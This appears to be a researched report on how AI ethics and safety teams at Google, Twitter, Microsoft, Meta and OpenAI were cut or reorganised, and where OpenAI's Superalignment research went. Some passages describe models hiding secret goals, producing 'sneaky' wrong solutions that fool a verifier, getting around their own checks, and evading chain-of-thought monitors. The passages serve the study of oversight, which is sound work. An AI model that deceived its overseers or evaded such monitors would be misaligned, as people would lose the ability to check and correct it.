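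Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told employees that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He also said it omitted research on making models more efficient and less biased. Those criticisms are reasonable, but they explain a request for revisions better than an order to withdraw the paper. Dean wrote that papers often need changes during review.

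The two sides also disagree about how Gebru left. She told a vice president, Megan Kacholia, that she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion of the paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). She also emailed a group for women at Google, urging them to stop writing diversity documents because nobody was accountable for the results. Google ended her employment the next day, without the transition period. Dean said Google had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired.

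The paper came out in March 2021 anyway. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists the authors as Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, Gebru and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. Dean had counted five Google authors, so three apparently removed their names. Google probably didn't delay publication at all, because Bender and McMillan-Major worked at a university and could publish without Google's permission. Philip Morris, by contrast, kept Victor DeNoble's nicotine paper out of print for more than two decades.

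Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. In Axios's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), a source said she had been searching company correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claim of discrimination. Both accounts could be true. Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had caused "a domino effect of trauma" for the team, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021).

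### The Ethical AI team under new leadership

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google announced that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would run a new center for responsible AI. A CNN story carried by KTVZ reported that ten teams would report to her, including Ethical AI. Google removed both of the team's leaders in less than three months and made the remaining staff part of a larger organization, but it never formally disbanded the team.

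In May 2021 Google promised to double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A year later it would not give current figures, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), and Alex Hanna, a former member of the Ethical AI team, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), a March 2022 post on Google's blog, put Croak's center and a separate governance team at more than 200 people together. That total doesn't settle whether Google kept its promise, which was about researchers.

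Hanna said Croak had encouraged the team to continue its research, but that getting permission to publish was difficult and depended heavily on which reviewer a paper got. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's organization, told Tech Brew that Google's product groups did not have to get ethics reviews from the organization, so his colleagues had to persuade them that ethics would improve the product. YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews, which he attributed to the complaints they received from users. The researchers would therefore have found it hard to get attention for a problem that users had not yet noticed.

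Tulsee Doshi, the organization's head of product, thought the merger had helped by giving the work more structure and visibility within Google. That may be true even if Hanna was right about publishing, because a central organization can make it easier to spread tools inside a company but harder to criticize the company in public.

### Two audits at Twitter

Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, known as META (unrelated to the company Meta). Two of Twitter's studies from 2021 show what researchers can do when a company cooperates.

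The first examined the program that cropped photos to fit users' screens. The program predicted which point in a photo people would look at first and was designed to keep that point in the picture. In September 2020, users complained that it favored light-skinned faces. One user ran 92 trials, which were too few to show whether it did.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, sorted photos of celebrities into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they joined a random photo from each side by side and recorded which person Twitter's cropping program chose, repeating this 10,000 times. If the program treated the groups equally, it would choose each about half the time. It chose white women over Black men 63.5 percent of the time, the largest gap. It generally chose women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over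 Black people.

The cause was less clear. When the researchers scored each photo separately before comparing them, the program still favored women, but it now favored Black men over white men. Many of the photos had dark backgrounds, so the program may have been responding partly to contrast. Users had also complained that the program focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photos of each sex, no more than three crops missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt.

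Yee and colleagues recommended removing this kind of cropping even though some of the gaps were small. They argued that a statistical test of equal treatment can't capture every way a crop might demean someone, and that users should decide how their own photos appear. Twitter began showing most photos uncropped in its phone apps in May 2021.

The second study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), tested whether Twitter's algorithm favored particular political parties. When Twitter began ranking posts by predicted interest in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of users with the old timeline, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The study compared these users with a sample of those who got the ranked timeline. It tracked 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020.

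Their measure of amplification was

amplification = (share of ranked users reached ÷ share of unranked users reached − 1) × 100%.

If a party's posts reached 2 percent of users with the old timeline and 5 percent of users with the ranked one, its amplification would be 150 percent. In six of the seven countries, all except Germany, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party on the right significantly more than its rival on the left.

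| Country | Main party on the left | Main party on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% |

These were the two largest differences. The study found no sign that the algorithm favored extreme parties over moderate ones, and no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified their posts. Party totals can still differ because they count each user once, so a party reaches more people if its politicians have different audiences.

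The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of users who choose their own settings. But people with the old timeline still saw posts that others had found through the ranking, which probably made the measured effects too small. It is also unclear from the study whether the difference came from the algorithm's design or from how the parties used Twitter.

### The layoffs of November 2022

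Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff in early November. *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022) reports that he blamed the company's losses. According to Gizmodo, Twitter's AI ethics team, META, was among the first teams cut. Business Insider, drawing on interviews in Wired, reported that Twitter fired all but one of the team's members.

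The team had seen this coming. Three weeks before the takeover, it posted a paper on bias in content moderation to an open-access service without waiting for peer review, and several more papers soon followed. One former employee said the team wanted to "stick a flag in the ground and say it exists". This was a sensible way to save findings before the team lost access to the company's systems, although other scientists had not checked them. The team could not save the planned studies that still needed Twitter's data.

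### Microsoft and Meta

Fortune (2023) described AI ethics teams as among the first projects that technology companies cut to save money. Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team in March 2023. The team had about 30 members in 2020 but about seven after a reorganization in October 2022, when a vice president, John Montgomery, told staff that more of the work would move into individual product teams. He also said that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and reported in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. But Ethics and Society had helped designers apply the rules to particular products, and the company-wide headcount doesn't show whether anyone took over that work.

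Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, The Information reported. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would bring them closer to core product development and that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. There is some evidence that safety work continued in the product group. In December Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens users' prompts and a chatbot's answers, along with tests of whether AI models write insecure code. The old team had also built tools for checking whether Meta's algorithms worked equally well for different groups of people, and it is much harder to tell from outside what happened to that work.

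### Where the researchers went

In December 2021, a year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit funded mainly by foundations. Hanna joined her in February 2022, as did Dylan Baker, an engineer from the Ethical AI team. DAIR reunited part of the old group, and its researchers can publish criticism of AI companies without needing a company's permission. But it is far smaller than Croak's organization was, and it has no internal access to Google's products.

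Mitchell joined Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models, in 2021. Chowdhury became a fellow at Harvard and described the takeover of Twitter in *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter’s Culture From the Inside* (2023). She also co-founded Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI systems. The nonprofit continued work she had started at Twitter, which in 2021 published the code for its cropping program and offered prizes to outsiders who found new biases in it. In August 2023, Humane Intelligence helped run an event at a hacker conference where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from eight companies misbehave.

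This work was easy to move because participants only need to use a model, not see its training data or the company's records. The company still has to give them access, and it can choose which models to offer.

### Model cards

A model card is a document that describes what an AI model is for, how well it works and where it may fail. Mitchell, Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), two years before the dispute at Google. They wanted to let buyers, regulators and other developers compare models on fairness as well as accuracy.

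The proposed card has nine sections, which *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists:

- model details
- intended use
- factors, such as the groups of people or conditions that may affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The original paper included sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic comment detector, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). The most important idea was to report results separately for different groups. A smile detector that is right 95 percent of the time might still make most of its mistakes on older men, and a single accuracy figure would not show this.

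Google kept using model cards after firing both of the team's leaders. Doshi said in 2022 that her organization was working on automating more of their production. Hugging Face offers a guidebook and a tool for writing them, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards from its site. Developers most often filled in the section on training and most often neglected those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. This suggests that more developers have adopted the format than the practice of looking for harm. The study also found that detailed cards moderately increased downloads, which gives developers a self-interested reason to write them.

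Later documentation schemes have built on model cards. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a set of standards for sharing AI models, says a card should cover risks and what the developer has done about them, with information about training data in a separate data card. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* used cards to meet requirements in a draft of the European Union's AI Act, such as describing a model's capabilities and limitations. The final law does not specifically require a model card, but since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation.

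As of 2026, the leading AI companies usually publish a model card or a longer "system card" with a major new model. The longest run to more than a hundred pages and include tests for dangers that the 2018 paper did not cover, such as helping people make weapons. The cards can still come late. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later.

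Model cards had several advantages over the rest of the team's agenda. Anyone could copy the format from a public paper, and developers could fill in a card without help from the people who invented the format. The cards also suited companies, which could publish one and still decide for themselves what to do about the problems it described.

### Research that needed Twitter's data

The study of political amplification was much harder to continue. It relied on a control group that Twitter had maintained since 2016, and on records of which posts appeared on each user's screen for at least half a second. The published paper describes the method in detail, but outsiders would need Twitter's help to repeat the study.

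Outside researchers lost other data in 2023, when Twitter ended free access to the interface they used to download posts in bulk. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics noted that much research on social media had focused on Twitter because it had been one of the most open platforms for academics. Jillian York wrote in The Information that the change had disrupted "countless large-scale research projects".

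Some researchers found another way to study Twitter's ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared volunteers' ranked and chronological timelines. The ranked timelines amplified Musk's posts far more than any other account's, while news outlets were much more prominent in the chronological ones. The researchers also asked the volunteers about the posts they saw, which gave them information they could not have gotten from Twitter's records alone.

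Research on political bias continued after the layoffs, but it lost its best method, and this one is only a partial replacement. Volunteers may differ from other users, and a study of this kind is too small to follow thousands of legislators across seven countries. It also doesn't show what someone's timeline would look like if they had never used the algorithm, because the accounts they follow may already reflect years of its recommendations.

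In *Update on AI Ethics*, Desmond quotes Joan Deitchman, a manager from the team, who said it had been pushing for "algorithmic transparency and algorithmic choice". Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023. The release was a poor substitute for the team's experiments because code without the data it runs on cannot show which posts people see.

### Google's responsibility staff in 2026

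Google has continued to reorganize its responsible AI staff. Around the start of 2024 it moved 90 percent of its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, to the trust and safety group in its global affairs division. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, lost her role as its leader, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. In April Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible AI teams in the research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

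In September 2026, however, Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team away from the people building the models and into global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that this brings the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. It is unclear how many of the team's members, if any, worked on the original Ethical AI team. If Pichai was right in 2024 that these researchers work better near the model builders, the move will make them less effective.

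Google still has a formal process for this work. Google (2026) says experts review its AI launches and it evaluates a wide range of risks before releasing a model or product. This commitment is broader than the voluntary reviews Lemoine described in 2022, although he was speaking only about his own organization. Outsiders would learn more about the reviewers' influence if Google published how often they delay or stop a launch.

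## OpenAI's Superalignment team: its plan, its resources and its end

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and disbanded it in May 2024, the same week that both of its leaders left. The team was preparing for AI systems much smarter than people, which nobody had built, whereas the ethics teams at Google and Twitter had mostly studied technology already in use. OpenAI publicly promised this work 20 percent of the compute (processing power for training and running AI models) that it had secured so far.

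### The four-year plan

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, could arrive before 2030 and might lead to human extinction. Companies mainly align AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and OpenAI did not expect them to do so reliably for a superintelligent system. OpenAI gave the new team four years to solve the core technical problems, and a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers.

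Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). That month Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team had about 20 people. He said work on aligning current models had already spread to other parts of OpenAI and probably involved more than a hundred people, so his team could concentrate on problems that did not exist yet.

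The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at the job as a person. OpenAI would then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align its smarter successors. Leike expected to hand over one kind of task at a time until AI did at least 99 percent of the work. He wanted to know within two years which techniques would make such a system trustworthy, and to have mostly finished building it within three. The team had already tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

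Filan objected that an AI that could do this research would need to be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems deceive people. He asked what would be left for the team to solve if it could make such a system safe. Leike replied that each task could be small, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, so the system would not need long-term goals of its own. Aligning a vastly smarter system on every kind of task, he said, would still be much harder. His answer is reasonable, but it depends on AI becoming useful for research before it becomes good at deceiving the researchers, and he acknowledged that nobody knew which would come first.

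### Five lines of research

OpenAI divided the agenda into five parts:

- Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that they cannot easily check themselves, for instance by having one model point out bugs in another model's code.
- Generalization research looks at how a model trained on tasks people can check will behave on tasks they can't.
- Robustness research, as OpenAI used the term, meant automating the search for situations in which a model behaves badly.
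- Automated interpretability uses AI to look for signs of trouble inside a model.
- Adversarial testing means deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the other methods detect them.

OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, but Leike said the explanations generally weren't very good. For adversarial testing, he suggested giving a model a harmless secret goal, such as getting someone to say a certain catchphrase. The team could then safely measure how well the model hid its goal.

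He also had a way to test scalable oversight. Researchers would plant a subtle flaw in a good piece of work and see whether people found it more often with an AI assistant's help. They could also train a copy of the assistant to recognize flawed work, then see how much more often it caught the flaw than the original assistant mentioned it when asked for a critique. A large difference would mean that the assistant could detect problems it was not reporting.

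Leike wanted to use each of the team's methods to check the others. The team might train one model using scalable oversight and test it with interpretability and generalization methods, then train a second model with the methods' roles reversed and compare the two. This is a good reason to keep the work in one team, since separate groups could each make progress on their own method and never run the comparison.

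### Weak teachers and strong students

The team published its first research paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), on December 14, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023). Nobody could test how well people supervise a superhuman AI, so the team used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

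The researchers first trained the small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. They hoped the student would surpass its teacher because large models have already learned much from their original training, so the teacher might only need to show the student what the task was.

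Their main measure was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, the student gets 72 percent, and the large model gets 90 percent when trained on correct labels. The student has gained 12 of a possible 30 points, or 40 percent of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it. A student can recover most of the gap and still make many mistakes. Recovering 80 percent in this example would mean a score of 84 percent, with 16 wrong answers in every hundred.

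Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language tests, which they converted into questions with two possible answers. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, using OpenAI's own data from training ChatGPT. A model that makes these predictions, called a reward model, supplies the ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

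| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Most successful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | More than 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Chatbot preferences | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings |

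The confidence method, which encouraged the student to trust its own answer even when the teacher disagreed, had the largest effect. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical recovery on language tests from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. But it helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size. The series of models that worked for chess made only a small difference on language tests and none on chatbot preferences. An initial round of training on the conversations raised recovery on chatbot preferences by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

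Students also learned some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy at predicting which chatbot reply people preferred often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Surprisingly, larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones did.

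The results were weakest on the task closest to how companies align their models, so those results deserve more weight than the ones from the language tests. Burns and colleagues similarly concluded that plain reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. They presented their improvements as evidence that progress was possible, but did not recommend using them in products.

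### How closely the experiment matches the real problem

Burns and colleagues identified two ways in which their experiment may have been too easy. One was that the large models had never trained specifically to imitate small ones. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human writing. A superhuman model might therefore learn to give the answer its human supervisor would give, including any mistakes. The large models in the experiment may have been less likely to fail in this way.

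The second problem is that the large models had probably seen people do similar tasks in their training data, for example in online forums. People can't write examples of superhuman work for a future model to train on, so its abilities may be harder to draw out. The researchers tested this on a small scale by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a stronger model that had been trained on unlabeled pictures. The student still did much better than its teacher. That is encouraging, but classifying pictures is very different from judging superhuman research.

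While developing their methods, the researchers also repeatedly checked them against the correct answers, which nobody could do on a task beyond human ability. They reduced the risk of misleading themselves by setting aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tests until late in the project.

The experiment improved the agenda's chances of survival because researchers outside OpenAI can run it cheaply. It needs only a weaker and a stronger model, and the team published its code. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), one of several later studies, follows the same three training steps and uses the same measure. But outsiders can't exactly repeat the work on chatbot preferences because the data belong to OpenAI.

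### The promise of 20 percent

Other parts of the plan needed far more compute. Leike told Filan that the team wanted to "turn compute into alignment", for example by using it to get better AI critiques or, eventually, to run more automated researchers. He called OpenAI's pledge the largest single investment in alignment so far. He said OpenAI had chosen 20 percent because it was large enough to show that the company was serious but left enough compute to develop new models.

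OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike explained that the compute "secured to date" included both what the company could already use and what it had on order. The pledge was therefore a fixed amount, which would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more.

OpenAI did not say when the team would receive the promised compute. A person familiar with the team told Fortune that nobody had explained whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year until a large final allocation (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, 5 percent a year would have given the team about 4 units by the time it disbanded. The last schedule would have given it 1 or 2, so OpenAI could have provided very little and still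 said it was on track.

It was also unclear which teams' compute would count toward the pledge. OpenAI had dedicated the 20 percent to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted compute used outside Superalignment. The pledge was as hard to check as CDC's promise to maintain "appropriate capabilities" in mine disaster research.

About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 percent. It got its compute from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Kahn's sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

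The refusals are more informative than the missing percentage, because low use in the first months could have been the team's own choice. In July 2023 Leike had said the team still had to work out how to spend so much compute wisely. But the team would not have asked for extra compute unless it had a use for it. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although Kahn does not say what they were.

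### Sutskever's loss of influence

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to remove him, and lost his seat when Altman returned after most of the staff rebelled. Sutskever also stopped working at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until May 2024, and Kahn's sources said he played no further part in running the team. They thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

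Another source told Kahn that the trouble had affected the team from the beginning. If so, the fight over Altman cannot have been the original cause, and OpenAI was probably giving other work priority within months of making its promise. Both accounts could be true if the team was short of compute from the start and then lost the person best able to get more.

When the team was disbanded in May 2024, it had already spent about six months without one of its leaders and had never received most of its promised resources. Comparing the team's output just before and just after that month would therefore miss much of the damage.

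### The disbanding in May 2024

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike was much more critical. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his posts of May 17, in which he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research.

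OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that some of them were moving to several different teams. OpenAI therefore kept many of the people who knew the work, at least initially, but they no longer shared a leader or a budget.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work as its models improved. They called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on testing models under development and do less theoretical work on future ones. But Superalignment had been running experiments too, and in its December paper it tried to use existing models to study a future problem.

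In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib thought the best explanation was that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He considered whether the team had simply become unnecessary and its two leaders were protesting to stay relevant. He rejected this because both men could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. That is a good argument against the idea that they were protecting their jobs, but it is weaker evidence of why OpenAI disbanded the team, since Sutskever had also tried to remove the chief executive.

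Salib did not consider that OpenAI might still want the research but prefer to organize it differently. OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that possibility seriously, while agreeing that critics had reason to be skeptical. It has some support, since Leike had told Filan that he worked at OpenAI partly because it was easier to cooperate with the teams building the models. But if OpenAI was only rearranging the work, it could have named a new owner for the four-year plan and said what would happen to the plan's compute. Altman and Brockman's reply, as Fortune reported it, did neither.

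More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. He was a critic who had himself resigned, and his estimate covered more than one team. OpenAI has since closed other groups, including the seven-person team described in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

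### Agreements not to criticize OpenAI

People who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the terms of the company's exit agreement, in a passage that Willison quotes on his blog. The agreement banned former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

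Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. According to Gizmodo, Vox then obtained documents with such provisions that Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed. This makes Altman's explanation harder to accept, but it does not prove that he knew, since executives do sign documents without reading every clause. Some employees had been given only a week to decide.

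On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also released most of them from the ban on criticism and promised to remove the ban from future agreements. It did not release those with "mutual" agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Kwon apologized for the distress the company had caused.

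The agreements make it harder to establish why the team ended. Kahn's article appeared two days before the reversal, and his sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or equity. Former staff who said nothing before then may still have been dissatisfied with how OpenAI had treated the team.

OpenAI's reversal dealt with criticism and equity, and there is no sign that it released anyone from the duty to protect confidential research. A former member of Superalignment could now complain publicly about the shortage of compute, but probably could not publish an unfinished experiment from OpenAI's files. Victor DeNoble's agreement with Philip Morris had similarly kept him from publishing his experiments.

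## Where each part of the Superalignment agenda went

Researchers have continued some version of all five parts of the agenda that OpenAI's Superalignment team announced in 2023, but no group has taken over the whole plan. Work on scalable oversight stayed mostly at OpenAI and turned into tools for checking AI-written code. Jan Leike and at least one of his colleagues took weak-to-strong generalization and the idea of an automated alignment researcher to Anthropic.

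Later work on the same subjects is easier to find than to trace to the team's research. Shared authors are the best evidence of a link, because people take their tacit knowledge with them. A citation shows at least that the later researchers knew the earlier work. A similar topic is weak evidence, since AI companies would probably have studied how to supervise stronger models even if Superalignment had never existed.

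### Three papers from work already under way

OpenAI researchers published three substantial papers in June and July 2024, soon after the company disbanded the team. All three came from projects that had started earlier, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI meant to continue the agenda.

The work on scalable oversight continued in a 2024 paper by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. A footnote credits "the superalignment scalable oversight team" and marks Leike as having left. The method resembled a test Leike had proposed in 2023. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code, recorded their changes, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used the rankings to train the critic.

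Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on code that contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, and over 80 percent of the time on code with planted bugs. The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but contractors who worked with it reported fewer false bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. The human reviewers were ordinary OpenAI contractors who reported a median of five years' Python experience, so the result shows that a critic can help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, but it is unclear how much it would help an expert.

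In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a strong model's reasoning easier to check. They trained a large model to solve grade-school math problems and a small one to judge the solutions. The large model was sometimes rewarded for "helpful" solutions, which were correct and accepted by the small model, and sometimes for "sneaky" ones, which were wrong but accepted as correct. As the models trained over several rounds, people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

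Training the large model only to be correct produced more right answers, but people found its solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by keeping solutions readable a "legibility tax". Their method also needs problems with known answers, so it can't yet be used on the kind the team was preparing for, where nobody knows the answer.

The third paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), belonged to the interpretability work. The researchers built a second model, a very large sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping concepts in GPT-4. In the acknowledgments, they thank Leike and Ilya Sutskever for leading Superalignment and David Farhi for "supporting our work after their departure", so they evidently still had some help inside OpenAI after both leaders left.

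### From a critic to a code reviewer

Maja Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's lead authors, stayed at OpenAI and kept working on oversight. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe an AI reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding system. They write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was not suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can look through the whole codebase and run the code, while most earlier attempts at AI code review gave the model little more than the changed lines.

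They also made the reviewer less sensitive. It misses more bugs as a result but raises fewer false alarms, which matters because programmers tend to stop using a tool that is often wrong. By October 2025 it was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. When it commented on a change, the author revised the code 52.7 percent of the time.

No other project begun at OpenAI after May 2024 has such a clear connection to Superalignment. It shares an author with Superalignment's research and credits that research as an influence, and people use the result every day. But its question is narrower than the original one. Trębacz and colleagues write that the work is "not about preparing for a distant future", and a programmer can usually confirm a bug once it is pointed out. The reviewer also uses the same underlying model as the system that writes the code, so the two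 may miss the same problems. The researchers watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks, but they have no clean way to measure this.

The group later moved from reviewing code to reviewing actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and others, describes a separate AI agent that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted workspace. Previously the user had to answer each request or give the coding agent full access. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz presented the code reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice".

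By May 2026 OpenAI had a team called Alignment Oversight. That month, OpenAI's careers site listed a job on the team, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), which has since closed to applications. The posting mentions long-term questions about how to supervise increasingly intelligent systems, but says projects typically last three to six months, compared with the four years Superalignment had given itself.

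### Interpretability and models' written reasoning

Leo Gao and Bowen Baker, who had both worked on the weak-to-strong paper, also stayed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most connections are set to zero. For simple tasks, the part of the network that performed them was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicts text about equally well. When the researchers disabled only that part, performance fell sharply, which suggests the model relied on it for the task.

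Shared authorship links this project to the Superalignment agenda, but the approach had changed. The 2023 plan was to have AI search a finished model for signs of trouble, whereas this project builds models that are easier for people to understand from the start. OpenAI was still hiring for its interpretability team in March 2026, according to *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026).

Gao, Baker and Farhi also co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. (The reference list of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) names them.) OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* describes a team that studies whether this reasoning is reliable enough to support scalable oversight. OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitors on its largest reinforcement learning runs.

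Chain-of-thought monitoring was not one of the five lines of research announced in 2023. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company saw the method's potential while developing reasoning models. He calls it OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment methods work, but says the company's ability to rely on it is declining. Models are getting better at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at manipulating what they do write. Some former Superalignment researchers now work on this method, which OpenAI considers more important than anything in their old plan.

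### Weaker links at OpenAI

The other lines of research are harder to follow inside the company. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines whether training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI changes its later behavior. Another OpenAI post reports that rewarding a few beneficial traits improved alignment more broadly. Both concern generalization, as the earlier research did, but neither examines whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels. Pavel Izmailov, second author of the weak-to-strong paper, had moved to a team working on reasoning by the time he spoke at an OpenAI Forum event.

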